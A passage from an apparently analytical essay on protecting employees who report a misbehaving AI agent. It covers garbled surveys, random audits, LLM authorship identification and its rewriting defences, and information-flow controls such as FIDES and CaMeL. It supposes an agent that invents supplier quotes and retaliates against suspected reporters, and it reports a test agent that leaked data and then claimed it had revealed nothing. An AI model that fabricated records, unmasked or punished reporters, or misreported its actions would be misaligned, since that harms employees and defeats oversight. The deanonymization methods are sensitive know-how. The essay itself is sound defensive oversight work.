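Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023), in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, tried this at two plants of a large clothing manufacturer in Bangladesh. In their method, which they call hard garbling, the survey software records every "yes" and a random share of "no" answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint doesn't prove that the respondent answered "yes".

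An older method, which Warner proposed in 1965, relies on the person answering to add the noise. A worker might roll a die in private, say "yes" if it shows 1 or 2, and otherwise tell the truth. But a frightened worker can ignore the die and say "no". If enough people do that, almost every remaining "yes" is real, and the people who gave those answers can't plausibly deny complaining. With hard garbling, the software adds complaints regardless of what the workers do.

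Interviewers telephoned 2,245 workers outside working hours. About four in five were women, whereas more than 90% of the managers were men. The interviewers asked whether, in the past year, a worker's line supervisor had threatened her, physically harassed her or sexually harassed her. The researchers randomly assigned workers to nine groups, which combined three features:

- **Garbling.** 1,069 workers answered with garbling and 1,176 answered directly.
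- **Team identifiers.** Interviewers did not ask 656 workers for their production line or supervisor's name.
- **Rapport.** Interviewers first chatted about family and hobbies with 1,220 workers, some briefly and some at length.

The garbling rate was 20%, so for two of every ten workers on a list, the software recorded a complaint whatever the worker said. Interviewers typed in coded answers, so they didn't know which "no" would become a "yes". They told each worker that if she said yes, she would not be the only one. One interviewer didn't follow the coding procedure, so the researchers discarded that person's 101 surveys. They also dropped one worker who was under 18, leaving 2,143 for analysis.

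The increases below exclude the automatic complaints. The first column covers workers who answered directly, named their team and had no extra conversation.

| | Reported when asked directly | Increase from garbling | Relative increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 9.9% | 4.5 points | 45% |
| Physical harassment | 1.5% | 4.4 points | 290% |
| Sexual harassment | 1.8% | 4.8 points | 271% |

The three increases are nearly the same size in percentage points. The relative increases for physical and sexual harassment are so large because hardly anyone reported either when asked directly. The estimates are also fairly rough. In slides with the same title, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2024) calculate the margins of error as they had originally planned, which gives a 95% range of about 0.7 to 8 percentage points for physical harassment. Garbling probably increased reporting, but the size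 of the effect is uncertain.

Removing team identifiers did not raise reporting by a statistically significant amount for any of the three offences. This is the most important result for anyone hoping to protect reporters by deleting details from a file. A 2022 draft by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues had found large increases for threats and physical harassment, but the later analysis did not confirm them, and the conclusion in the 2024 slides is that removing identifiers "does not help". A moderate benefit is still possible, since the range for physical harassment runs from a fall of about 1 point to a rise of about 6.

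However, the workers without team identifiers were not anonymous, because the interviewers had called them on numbers supplied by the company's personnel department. A worker could reasonably assume that somebody knew who she was, even if she didn't name her supervisor. The experiment is therefore evidence against removing a few details while the person remains easy to find, but it is much weaker evidence about a channel that never collects her identity.

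Workers may also have responded to reassurance rather than to the garbling itself, since only the garbled groups were told that the system made it safe to report. Boudreau and colleagues have some evidence against this explanation. Right after the harassment questions, they asked everyone directly whether their supervisor had obstructed a request for leave. Workers in the garbled groups were no more likely to say yes, although a general feeling of safety should have affected that answer too. About 9% of workers in the garbled groups got at least one of two comprehension questions wrong, but counting all of those workers as "no" still left increases of 3.6 to 3.8 points. The researchers admit that this doesn't settle the matter, and propose repeating the survey with the same script and a garbling rate of only 1 in 100. If reporting still rose, the wording would explain much of the effect.

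### Working back to the true share

Nobody can tell which complaints are real, but the company can still estimate how many there are. Let $t$ be the share of people who say yes and $g$ the chance that the software turns a "no" into a "yes". The recorded share $q$ includes everyone who said yes, plus a fraction $g$ of everyone else:

$$q = t + (1-t)g, \quad \text{so} \quad t = \frac{q-g}{1-g}.$$

If 5% of workers say yes and $g$ is 20%, the recorded share is $0.05 + 0.95 \times 0.20 = 0.24$. Working backwards from the recorded share gives $(0.24 - 0.20)/0.80 = 0.05$. Of every 24 recorded complaints, 5 are genuine (about one in five) and 19 are automatic.

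This deniability requires a larger sample. If the software makes a separate random choice for each worker, the variance of the estimate is proportional to $0.24 \times 0.76/0.80^2 = 0.285$, compared with $0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.0475$ for direct questions. The company would therefore have to survey six times as many workers to get an equally precise estimate.

Most of the extra error comes from not knowing how many automatic complaints the software has added. Boudreau and colleagues avoided most of it by fixing the number at two in every ten. With that change, a company has to survey only about 25% more workers than it would with direct questions. But the fixed number also gives workers less protection if the records leak. A supervisor who sees three complaints in a batch of ten, and knows that two were automatic, can be sure that at least one is real.

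Repeating the survey can also weaken this protection. The manufacturer wanted to collect feedback continuously. If it asked the same question every month and could link each worker's answers, a worker whose supervisor kept harassing her would have a complaint recorded every time. A worker with nothing to report would have three complaints in a row only 0.8% of the time. If 5% of workers are being harassed this way, there is about an 87% chance that three complaints in a row are genuine. Reusing the same automatic answers each month wouldn't solve this, because any switch from "no" to "yes" would then have to be real. The company would do better to store the answers without anything that links them from one month to the next.

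### What deniability costs

If the company surveyed 1,000 workers and investigated every recorded complaint, it would open 240 cases, 190 of them without cause. CEPR, a network of economists, points out in a note on the study that automatic complaints against innocent managers limit how severe the response can be. Boudreau and colleagues think a company could reasonably send a manager to a training seminar or review his work more thoroughly, but not dismiss him.

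Garbling also limits what the company can do for a worker who was harassed. It can't treat her complaint as more credible than the four automatic ones, and it can't ask her what happened without undoing the garbling. For the same reason, the researchers could ask workers who complained under direct questioning whether they had also used the factory's internal channels, but could not ask the garbled groups. A garbled survey can show that a plant has a problem, but an employee who wants her own case investigated still needs an ordinary channel.

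Deniability also protects people who lie. A worker who wants her supervisor's job can accuse him, knowing that nobody can prove she did. Boudreau and colleagues looked for such false accusations by comparing workers with and without eight years of schooling, an informal requirement for promotion to supervisor, and found no consistent difference. But a false complaint would have achieved very little in their survey, because it only changed a total that went to senior management. They warn in their slides that, over time, workers may start to misreport and managers may retaliate more harshly.

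*Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2019) shows how waiting for a second complaint, as a company might do to guard against false ones, can backfire. Suppose a supervisor has two workers and loses his job if the company thinks it likely enough that he has harassed at least one of them, which in practice takes two complaints. If he values the job far more than the harassment, he harasses one worker at most. His victim then expects to be the only one who complains, so she expects her complaint to fail, and in the model a failed complaint exposes her to retaliation. The other worker has more reason than the victim to expect a second complaint, so if she holds a grudge against him, a false complaint seems more likely to succeed.

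Complaints then depend less on what the supervisor did and more on what each worker expects the other to do. As the punishment grows relative to what the supervisor gains from the offence, complaints become almost uninformative and offences become more likely. But with only one possible accuser, a heavier punishment drives offences towards zero.

This is a serious objection to relying on garbling alone, because a deniable complaint achieves nothing if the company won't act until it receives a second one. In the Bangladesh data, when a team had at least one worker who reported sexual harassment, the chance that it had a second was only 8%, compared with 17% for threats. Boudreau and colleagues conclude that a rule requiring several complainants would miss most cases. These figures somewhat overstate how isolated victims were, because they cover only about seven workers per team, and teams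 averaged 53.

Pei and Strulovici suggest smaller punishments, fewer subordinates under one person, and a separate judgement on each alleged offence. But separate judgements can convict one person while acquitting another who is more likely to have done something wrong. In a later version, *Crime Aggregation, Deterrence, and Witness Credibility* (Pei and Strulovici, 2021), they find that convicting people based on the probability that they committed at least one crime lowers the largest number of crimes anyone commits but raises the expected frequency of crime.

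Their argument seems to conflict with the advice to scale up enforcement, but the two are compatible if the decider acts more often rather than more harshly. A company might quickly suspend an AI agent's access to one task after a doubtful complaint, and reserve permanent shutdown for cases with solid evidence. Credibility is also less of a problem when the company can check the facts, as it can with an invented quote, because nobody needs to wait for a second employee to agree.

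### Random audits of an AI agent

Britain introduced something close to random audits of company accounts in 2004. Until then, its Financial Reporting Review Panel had examined a company's accounts only after a credible complaint. It then began reviewing between 180 and 270 sets of accounts a year, whether or not anyone had complained. Complaints rose from an average of 4 a year to about 50. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that a company's own auditors, who usually know most about its accounts, could now complain without the client being sure that they had. They call this only an anecdote, because accounting rules were changing across Europe at the same time. Muço (2019), in *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing*, says audits could also encourage people to come forward by making it more likely that someone will listen.

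Suppose the purchasing agent places 40 orders a month and invents quotes for four of them. Each month, auditors pick ten orders by lottery and check the quotes with the suppliers. They have a 70% chance of picking at least one invented quote. If an employee has reported an order, they put it among the ten in place of a randomly chosen one, and so are certain to find it. If employees report in 10% of months, the chance that someone reported after the auditors find an invented quote is

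$$\frac{0.10 \times 1}{0.10 \times 1 + 0.90 \times 0.70} \approx 0.14.$$

The discovery has raised the chance of a report only from 10% to 14%. The audit would also catch the misconduct in most months, even if nobody reported it.

Random audits suit software better than they suit people. An honest supervisor may resent an investigation and lose standing because of it. Checking a purchasing agent whose quotes are genuine burdens only the auditors who make the calls and the suppliers who answer them. The company could even check all 40 orders, and then no one could tell from the discovery of an invented quote whether someone had reported it. The company would still need people to report conduct that leaves no record.

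The company would lose much less of the agent's work by randomising the audits, and restricting the agent only when an audit finds a problem, than by restricting the agent at random. If it withdrew the agent's authority to place orders in 20% of the months without a report, it would lose the agent's work in 18 months out of every 100 for no reason.

An audit prompted by a report has to look like every other audit. If auditors usually check ten orders on the first Monday of the month but turn up on a Thursday asking about office chairs, the agent can infer that someone made a report, and the lottery no longer protects that person. The agent also must not be able to read the lottery results, or it could work out which order the auditors had added. The company has to keep paying for audits that find nothing, because if it drops them after a quiet year, the next audit will again suggest that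 someone made a report.

The company could also run a garbled survey of employees who work with the agent. If 5% of 200 employees had a complaint, the file would hold about 48 complaints, of which 10 would be real and 38 added automatically. But the garbling has to happen before the software stores anything. In Bangladesh the interviewers heard the true answers, and a company that used an AI system to make the calls might keep those answers in a transcript of every call.

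### Where the comparison with people fails

The Bangladesh survey changed how safe workers felt, but it did not test whether garbling prevents retaliation. Boudreau and colleagues describe leaks of individual answers as existing only in the workers' minds, and they measured what workers were willing to say, not what supervisors did next. Random audits won't make an employee more willing to report the purchasing agent if she has never thought of it as a danger. She may still need the protection, and whether she gets it depends on how the agent reacts to an audit.

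The theoretical model assumes the accused weighs the odds correctly. A language model might instead treat any audit as proof that somebody complained and go after the most obvious suspect. The company could tell it that audits are random, but the factory experiment offers no evidence that this would work. Employees are easier to reassure because an interviewer can explain the lottery and check that they understood.

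The larger difficulty is that an AI agent may lose very little by retaliating. In the model, random interventions work because they force the accused to keep punishing people who said nothing. A supervisor who did that would soon have trouble running his production line. An agent that can send messages with almost no effort has much less to lose, as in the case where the agent targeted all five possible reporters at once. The table repeats Chassang and Padró i Miquel's example with a smaller loss to the accused from retaliating and everything else unchanged.

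| Cost to the accused per unit of harm | Best rate of action after a report | Best rate of action after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50% | 5% |
| 1 | 50% | 28% |
| 0.1 | 50% | 42% |

At a cost of 0.1, the decider has to act after silence almost as often as after a report, so reports barely affect whether it acts. That is tolerable if acting means checking ten more quotes, but not if it means taking an agent out of service. Random audits would therefore protect reporters best where another safeguard, such as human approval of the agent's messages, already makes retaliation difficult.

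## How well language models can tell who wrote an unsigned report

The Bangladesh survey recorded only "yes" or "no". An employee who wants someone to look into a particular order has to write a few sentences, which contain her vocabulary, her punctuation and usually some facts about her job. An agent that obtains the report can compare it with other writing by her and her colleagues. To identify her this way, it doesn't need to find her name in a search or in training data, as in the matplotlib case, or match the event to its own logs.

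Investigators have long unmasked anonymous writers this way, but it took hours per person or required data already organized into tables. In 2026, several research groups measured how much of this work language models can do.

### Precision and recall

Suppose an agent reads 100 unsigned complaints and has other writing by every author. It names an author for 50 of the complaints and is right about 45. Its precision, the share of its guesses that are right, is 45/50, or 90%. Its recall, the share of all the authors that it names correctly, is 45/100, or 45%.

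The agent can trade recall for precision, or the reverse. If it names only the 20 authors it is most sure of and gets 19 right, precision rises to 95% and recall falls to 19%. Recall means little without the matching precision, so researchers usually fix the precision and then report the recall.

### Matching accounts by what people write

Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, built three tests in which they already knew the right answers:

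- They took 987 LinkedIn profiles whose owners had linked to them from Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers. After removing names and links from the Hacker News side, they looked for each person among about 89,000 accounts.
- They divided the comments of 9,781 Reddit users who discuss films into two sets, according to the forum, and tried to match the sets.
- They divided other Reddit users' comments by date, with a year's gap in between, and looked for 5,000 people among 10,000 candidates.

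Their method has four stages. First, a language model condenses each person's posts into a summary of jobs, interests, places and habits. Software then converts the summaries into lists of numbers, so that similar summaries get similar numbers, and picks the closest candidates. Next, a language model compares that shortlist with the target and chooses the best match, and in the first two tests a second model checks the choice. Finally, a confidence score determines whether the system gives a name or gives no answer.

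For comparison, they adapted an older attack that Narayanan and Shmatikov had used to match anonymous Netflix ratings to public film reviews. The adapted version compares lists of facts, such as employers and programming languages, and gives more weight to rare ones.

At 90% precision, the language models had a recall of up to 68%, compared with almost zero for the older method. When they searched all 89,000 accounts in the LinkedIn test, their recall was about 55% at 90% precision and 45% at 99%. The older method found 0.1% of people at either precision. Film comments were much harder to match, with a recall of 8.5% at 90% precision, partly because the summaries in that test contained only films, estimated ratings and dates.

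Recall fell slowly as the number of candidates grew. At 90% precision, it was 68% with 1,000 Hacker News accounts to search and 55% with about 89,000. Lermen and colleagues project about 45% for a million accounts.

They also gave edited Hacker News profiles to an agent with web search and asked it to identify the person behind each one. It correctly identified 226 of 338, again at 90% precision, at a cost of $1 to $4 per profile. The agent also read interviews with 33 scientists, which Anthropic had partly redacted before publication, and appears to have identified 9 of the scientists.

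These recall figures are probably too high for people who are trying to hide their identity, because the people tested had linked to their LinkedIn pages from a discussion site. The system also had each person's posting history, whereas a complaint is usually a single text.

### Naming a writer from one text

In April 2026 the journalist Kelsey Piper gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 a 125-word passage from an unpublished column about a television series and asked who wrote it. The model named her. She writes in *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, published in The Argument, that she had turned memory off and that a friend got the same answer on his own computer. ChatGPT and Gemini each named a different well-known writer.

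Piper points out that the start of a political column narrows the list of likely authors, so she tried other kinds of writing. Opus 4.7 also identified her from a draft school progress report, a film review and a college application essay she had written 15 years earlier. It needed about 500 words to identify her from a fantasy novel. The model's explanations were often nonsense, and she suspects that it makes them up after naming the author.

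Other journalists got similar results. FlowingData's *Writing style as your digital fingerprint* (2026) quotes Megan McArdle, who needed 1,132 words of an unpublished science fiction novel before Claude named her. According to Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026), Tom Chivers repeated the test successfully with a passage from his 2019 book. His result is weaker evidence because the book may have been in the model's training data.

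All three have published a great deal under their own names. Patrick Stevens, who wrote *Claude knows who you are*, calls himself one of the most minor personalities on the internet. When he described a wrestling move, a subject he had hardly ever mentioned online, Opus 4.7 reliably named him. His question also told the model that it had identified him before, which may have encouraged it to guess. Readers who tried to repeat the test had mixed success. In the online discussion, one found that Claude named Stevens only after learning that the author was British.

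A model's answer can also change between runs. In *A case study on truesight capabilities of Claude Opus 4.7* ("truesight" is a nickname for this ability), Järviniemi gave the model the same short message in Finnish 30 times. It named him, or someone with his surname, in 4 runs and a different writer in 23.

The model did not name Piper's friends who publish little under their real names. But when she gave it one such friend's messages from a group chat, it guessed two other members of the group, both close friends of the author. Piper thinks that friends pick up each other's writing habits. One of her readers suggests that the model started from Piper, who is known for this kind of test, and guessed people connected to her. Wrongly naming the author's friends could do a lot of damage in an office.

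Claude Opus 4.8, the next version, seemed to be worse at the task. Stevens reports in *Claude doesn't know who you are* that it refused far more often and never named him. A commenter got the right answer from 500 words of one post, but for another text the model answered only after four rounds of persuasion, and then with twenty wrong names. Commenters disagreed about whether Anthropic had trained the model not to answer or its ability had weakened.

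### Later models, and the people they don't know

Whatever happened in Opus 4.8 did not last. *Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, November 2026) tested much stronger models on 15,136 anonymous reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public. With no search tool and no list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews. Claude Opus 5.5, less than two months older, did so for 49%.

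The model identified familiar writers far more often than unfamiliar ones. Desai and colleagues had it rate its familiarity with each reviewer's name from 0 to 3. It identified the reviewer for 76% of reviews by people it rated 3, and for none by people it rated 0. On Reddit, it named the account behind 69% of comments by users with more than 500 recent posts in the same forum, but only 2% of comments by users with none. It identified the author of 4% of short stories by writers without a page on the book site Goodreads.

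The model's confidence also helped indicate which guesses were right. On the public texts, when Fable 5.2 gave a confidence of 25% or more, it was right 87% of the time. An agent could therefore act on its more confident guesses and ignore the rest.

Both style and subject matter can reveal who wrote a text. Given five keywords about a research paper's topic, Opus 5.5 could name one of its authors for 12% of papers. This rose to 53% with the title and abstract, and to 76% with the full text. The test covered only 34 papers, but its results fit those for reviews, where Fable 5.2 named 80% of reviewers who cited their own work and 17% of those who didn't.

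Refusals offered little protection, since Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 refused on fewer than 2% of documents when the researchers queried them directly. Through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, Fable 5.2 gave no answer for 323 of 1,258 Reddit comments, compared with 14 when queried directly. The instructions and software around a model evidently affect whether it will name someone, so a model that refuses in one product may not refuse in another.

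### Rewriting the report

The easiest defence is to have a language model rewrite the text. Desai and colleagues told Gemini 4 Argon to disguise the style and keep the meaning. Opus 5.5's success rate at identifying the writer then fell from 17% to 10% on Reddit comments, and from about 41% to 15% on a small set of private reviews. Rewriting gave much less protection to writers who were very familiar to Opus 5.5. Of 34 stories by such writers, it attributed 32 correctly before rewriting and 27 or 28 afterwards.

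Rewriting hides an author better when the rewriter knows which habits to change. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, built a system that compares news articles on measures such as sentence length and the share of words that appear only once. They used the system's reasoning to tell a model which habits to remove. In one test, the system used 500 stored articles by a target journalist to decide which new articles were by the same person. It scored 0.83 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The score fell to 0.76 after an ordinary paraphrase and to 0.56, not far above guessing, after guided rewriting. When the system had to find the author without a named target, its top three guesses included the right person for 15.6% of the original articles, 3.5% of the paraphrases and 1.2% of the guided rewrites.

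Zhang and Zhang used an automatic similarity measure to check that the meaning stayed largely the same. But a text can score high on such a measure even if one date or amount has changed, and that detail may be the most important fact in a complaint.

Other researchers have tried to remove identifying facts as well as style. Li, Wen and Li (2026), in *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, started with 53 interview transcripts whose speakers an agent with web search had already identified. Their system uses a model that can search to list the details that could lead to a person. It then blanks out those passages, writes several vaguer replacements, and keeps the version that reveals least.

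An ordinary tool for removing names and other identifiers left 26 to 40 of the 53 people identifiable, depending on which model did the searching. An earlier anonymiser based on a language model left 10 to 12, and the new system's best versions left 0 to 7. To measure how much content the new system kept, Li and colleagues broke the transcripts into thousands of small units, each pairing a fact about the speaker with something they said. Between 72 and 76% of these units survived. The searching models were weaker than the best ones available by late 2026, and they searched the web rather than a company's mailboxes.

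In *Aggregation-Aware Synthetic Text Generation Against Authorship Re-Identification*, Ma, Squicciarini and Rajtmajer (2026) publish synthetic posts in place of the originals. One model reduces each post to an abstract version, and another writes several synthetic posts from it. Software then chooses the ones that together look least like the author's other synthetic posts and most like other people's.

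When an attacker had one rewritten Reddit post to work from, a list of eight suspects out of 250 users included the right author 2.9% of the time, compared with 3.2% by chance. Rewriting protects authors less when the attacker has more of their texts. With sixteen posts per person on a set of blogs, the list included the author 61% of the time, compared with 84% and 94% for two older rewriting methods. The rewritten Reddit posts scored about 73 out of 100 on an automatic test of whether they kept their meaning.

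In those tests, the attacker compared synthetic posts only with other synthetic posts. An agent at work would compare a synthetic report with real messages. The closest test to this is by Ma and colleagues, who matched synthetic versions of journalists' tweets with their real articles, and synthetic versions of their articles with their real tweets. The attacker picked the right journalist out of 500 about 1 to 2% of the time.

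Rewriting may still be unreliable for short, practical messages. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity from LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) studied what people type to AI systems. One of their datasets contains programmers' instructions to coding agents, and in half of the conversations the programmer wrote fewer than about 60 words. The researchers removed user names, file paths and project names, then tried to match recent conversations to older ones.

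Language models correctly linked at least one conversation for 50 to 75% of about 30 known users, while wrongly accepting no more than 10% of people who weren't in the older data. Two rewriting tools had a negligible effect. One imposed the same formal style on everyone, and the other replaced names and removed quirks such as catchphrases and emoji. Pham and colleagues point out that a user counts as identified if even one conversation is linked to them, so a defence has to work every time. Disguising the style also doesn't change the subject of the conversation. If only one programmer in the data works on a payment system, a question about payment systems points to that person even after rewording.

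### A few dozen colleagues

No experiment described here took place in an office where an agent was trying to identify who had reported it, so applying the results to that setting is extrapolation. Three things would make this easier for the agent there.

An agent trying to identify who reported it would have far fewer people to consider than in the Hacker News test. If recall in that test kept rising at the same rate as the pool got smaller, it would reach about 78% with 40 candidates. That figure assumes a long posting history for each person, so it is an upper guess for a single report.

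The report's author would also almost certainly be among the candidates. A complaint about a company's internal purchasing agent probably comes from someone who works with it, whereas the person behind an anonymous internet account may not appear in the investigator's data at all.

Finally, stored messages could help an agent identify authors who aren't famous. Fable 5.2 could not name people whose writing it had never read, but an agent with access to company email can read everyone's messages. When Zhang and Zhang's system listed 20 possible authors for a news article, the list included the right one 1.2% of the time without stored articles and 78% of the time with them. Results improved until the system had about 300 articles per person. Office messages are much shorter than news articles, but many employees have sent thousands of them.

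But a complaint may be hard to attribute, because it is short and because people write differently to a compliance office than to a friend at work. Ma and colleagues cite an earlier Reddit study in which a list of eight suspects included the author 2% of the time with one comment and 93% of the time with sixteen. Zhang and Zhang's system scored 0.83 with one target but 0.36 when it had to tell ten apart. An agent with one short report and 40 possible authors might well be unable to name the right one with confidence.

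Lermen and colleagues aimed for high precision, so that any name their system gave would probably be right. An agent trying to identify who reported it may not need that precision. If it loses little from each attempt, it can do well with a ranked list of suspects.

The purchasing agent shows how this works. Silencing the reporter is again worth 30 to it. Suppose $N$ colleagues could have written the report, all equally likely at first, and its wording fits the real author $L$ times better than it fits each of the others. The chance that she wrote it is then

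$$\frac{L}{L + N - 1}.$$

The values of $L$ in the table are invented. The figure in brackets is the most the agent could lose by making an attempt against her before the attempt stopped being worthwhile.

| Form of the report | 40 possible authors | 3 possible authors |
|---|---|---|
| Free text ($L = 20$) | 34% (10.2) | 91% (27.3) |
| Rewritten text ($L = 3$) | 7% (2.1) | 60% (18) |
| Tick-boxes with no personal clues ($L = 1$) | 2.5% (0.75) | 33% (10) |

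When 40 people could have written a report, the free text alone makes the real writer a strong suspect, and rewriting it to disguise her style removes most of that risk. If the report describes an order that only three people handled, the rewritten version still points to her with 60% probability. Disguising the style is therefore of limited use unless someone also removes the details that narrow the list of possible writers.

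The calculation also assumes that the wording identifies the right person. When it doesn't, the agent targets a colleague who never complained. The method of Ma and colleagues could make such mistakes more likely, because it deliberately makes a text resemble other people's writing. They warn that it may link a text to the wrong user, and advise extra safeguards for small groups, which would include an office of 40.

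A match in style doesn't prove who wrote something, because models can imitate people. Desai and colleagues had Opus 5.5 write Reddit comments in the style of particular accounts, giving it only the user name and the forum. The model then mistook at least one of two imitations for the real person's work in 45% of the cases where it knew the account well and could recognise its real comments. An employee whose style matches a report could truthfully say that a machine might have written it. That might help her in a hearing, but an agent could threaten her because of the match without holding a hearing.

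### Free text, rewritten text or tick-boxes

Free text keeps the details an investigator can use, but it also makes the employee easiest to identify. Suppose she writes that on 14 October the agent attached a quote for office chairs, and that when she phoned the supplier, nobody there had heard of it. An investigator can call the supplier the same day, see how she found out, judge whether she might have misunderstood, and quote her own words later.

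A careful rewrite might read, "In the autumn, the agent used a quote that the supplier had not issued." This keeps the accusation but no longer identifies the order, so at 40 orders a month, the investigator has about 120 to consider. In Li and colleagues' interviews, a quarter of the content was a reasonable loss because researchers wanted general themes. But the details that reveal who wrote a complaint are often the ones that let someone check it. A rewrite is also weaker as testimony, since nobody can tell which words were the reporter's or whether the model changed a fact. She could catch errors by reading it before it is submitted, but the details would still be missing.

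She could also give a model a few notes and have it write the report. Desai and colleagues found that models named the author of only 1 to 4% of public reviews that a detector had classified as AI-written. But if she uses the company's own assistant, her notes may stay in its history, where another agent could find them. The intake would have the same problem if it rewrote reports using the reported agent or anything that shares the agent's files.

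A form with tick-boxes removes her style completely. She might tick "invented or altered a document" and "July to December", and write nothing. That leaves about 240 orders to check. If the agent invented quotes for 24 of them, an auditor who checked 30 at random would find at least one of the 24 about 97% of the time, so the missing details would hardly matter. If the agent invented quotes for only one order, the auditor would find it about 12% of the time. A form can therefore work well for repeated misconduct that leaves records, but badly for a single event.

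A tick-box form also captures only what its designer thought of. Before February 2026, for example, no form had a box for an AI agent publishing an attack on a volunteer who rejected its code. An "other" box with room for an explanation solves this, but brings back the free text. If a threat was made in a conversation that nobody recorded, a tick gives the investigator almost no information, and the employee would have to tell somebody what happened.

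Tick-boxes can identify people too. Five questions with four answers each allow 1,024 combinations, far more than the number of employees in the example. Lermen and colleagues cite Sweeney's finding that postcode, birth date and gender are enough to single out 87% of Americans. Of these studies, their film test is the most like a form, because it reduced people's comments to titles, ratings and dates. At 90% precision, recall was 3% for people whose two sets of comments shared one film, and 48% for people whose sets shared ten or more.

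A form should therefore ask what the agent did and leave out the employee's team, her role and how she found out. Omitting how she found out loses useful information, because an investigator would treat a phone call to the supplier differently from a rumour. The form could instead offer two broad choices, "I saw evidence myself" and "someone told me", which reveal little about her as long as many colleagues could tick either one.

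## Keeping reporters' names out of what the agent can read

A tick-box form can omit an employee's name, but an investigator who wants to talk to her has to learn it and will probably write it down. If the agent she reported can search the investigator's notes, the form protects her for a few days at most. The company could instruct the agent to ignore the name, or it could keep the name out of the agent's context.

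### An instruction leaves the name in place

Telling a model to ignore a name leaves the name in its context, where it can still affect the output. *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) traces how an irrelevant sentence about computers affects a model's answer to a question about the capital of Germany. Information about computers can reach the point where the model predicts its answer, alongside the information that supports "Berlin".

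Forbidding a word can even make it more likely. In *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), a small open model was asked for France's capital and told not to use the word "Paris", but it often did anyway. In 27% of such failures, the request had raised the word's probability. Some larger models also fail to follow instructions. In *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance* (2026), researchers told four of them to disregard the wording of a tool's description when reporting on a task. The wording still shifted the reports of Gemini and Grok about as much as before. Claude Opus 4.5 stopped using the tool, and GPT-5.1 used it too rarely for a comparison. A company that relied on an instruction would have to retest it on every new model.

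Ordinary office work shows a similar gap between knowing a rule and following it. Baek, Noh and colleagues, in *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, report a joint test that the Singapore and Korean AI safety institutes ran in 2026. They gave three agents 12 routine tasks, such as welcoming new employees, handling refunds and booking flights. No attacker tried to plant instructions. The institutes looked for five kinds of failure:

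- not recognising sensitive data, such as a password;
- giving information to the wrong audience;
- breaking an explicit rule about handling data;
- retrieving or passing on more than the task needs;
- opening records outside the task.

Each institute built its own version of the tests and ran every agent ten times on each task. The agent did the task entirely correctly in 387 of the 703 runs that finished within the set limits. It also mishandled data at least once in just over half of those 387 runs.

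| Agent's model | Runs with the task fully correct | Of those, runs with no data mishandled |
|---|---|---|
| A (developer keeps it private) | 130 | 43 (33%) |
| B (developer keeps it private) | 137 | 95 (69%) |
| C (anyone can download it) | 120 | 51 (43%) |

This standard is strict, because one slip makes the whole run a failure. The agents passed individual data-handling criteria at least 80% of the time, but one slip is enough to expose a reporter. In one refund case, an agent noted in its reasoning that it must not reveal the customer's internal risk flags, then sent the customer a message containing them and reported that it had revealed nothing.

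That agent needed the flags to handle the refund, so nobody could have withheld them. But an agent that manages purchasing or mail can do its job without knowing who reported it. Unlike the agents in the joint test, it may also have something to gain from knowing.

### A separate model that passes on less

In *Air Gap*, Bagdasaryan, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) proposed an early design for withholding data. Their AirGapAgent is a personal assistant made of two models. The first, the minimiser, reads the task and all the user's data, and picks out the facts the task requires. The second receives only those facts and talks to the outside party. The outside party's messages never reach the minimiser, so they can't make it release more.

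The researchers invented 20 people, each with 26 facts such as age, phone number and medication, and eight tasks such as booking a restaurant table. The outside party either asked for a fact plainly or made up an emergency, such as an alien invasion, to justify the request. Without a minimiser, an assistant running on Gemini Ultra withheld 94% of the private facts when asked plainly, but only 45% when the request included an emergency. With the minimiser, it withheld 97% in both cases, but the share of appropriate plain questions it answered correctly fell from 99% to 89%.

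Names were among the facts the minimiser protected worst. On a harder set of tasks, it left out unneeded names only 63% of the time. It also left out fewer private facts overall, 57% instead of 90%, when the researchers replaced a precise description of the task with only its general area, such as health care, which is about as vague as "Manage the company's mail".

A fixed rule that deletes the "reported by" field is more reliable than a model's judgement. A minimiser is more useful for free text, where a name can turn up anywhere. But it has to read the name to remove it, so the reported agent can't do this job.

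### Labels, hidden values and outside checks

Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data, listing who may read it, and software outside the model enforces the label. If somebody combines two pieces of data, $x$ and $y$, into a new one, $z$, only people who may read both originals may read the result. With $R$ for the set of permitted readers,

$$R(z) = R(x) \cap R(y).$$

Suppose only the compliance officer and an investigator may read a report, while they and every manager may read the staff directory. Then only the officer and the investigator may read a summary that draws on both.

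Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, used labels like these in a system called FIDES. They wanted to stop prompt injection, in which an outsider plants text in an email or web page and a model mistakes it for instructions. FIDES hides restricted data from the planner, the model that chooses the agent's actions, but still lets the planner use it. For example, a compliance officer might ask a mail agent to acknowledge case 14:

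1. The agent requests the contact address for the case. The software stores the address and gives the agent a placeholder, "contact_1".
2. The agent writes a command to send the standard acknowledgement to "contact_1".
3. The software checks the labels to see whether this recipient may read this message.
4. The software replaces the placeholder with the real address and sends the message.
5. The delivery receipt inherits the address's label, so the software hides that too.

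CaMeL, another system from 2025, separates the work more strictly. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model turns the user's request into a short program. A second model, which has no tools, extracts facts from documents. An interpreter runs the program, records each fact's source and permitted readers, and checks a rule before every tool call. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) contrasts this with confining an agent to certain tools. Confinement alone doesn't stop an agent that is allowed to send email from putting sensitive data in a plausible message.

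The two systems differ in whether the planner can read a hidden value. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) write in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that CaMeL's plan can't depend on what the tools return. A FIDES planner can choose to read a hidden value, but doing so puts tighter limits on its later actions. To protect a reporter, a company would have to switch that option off.

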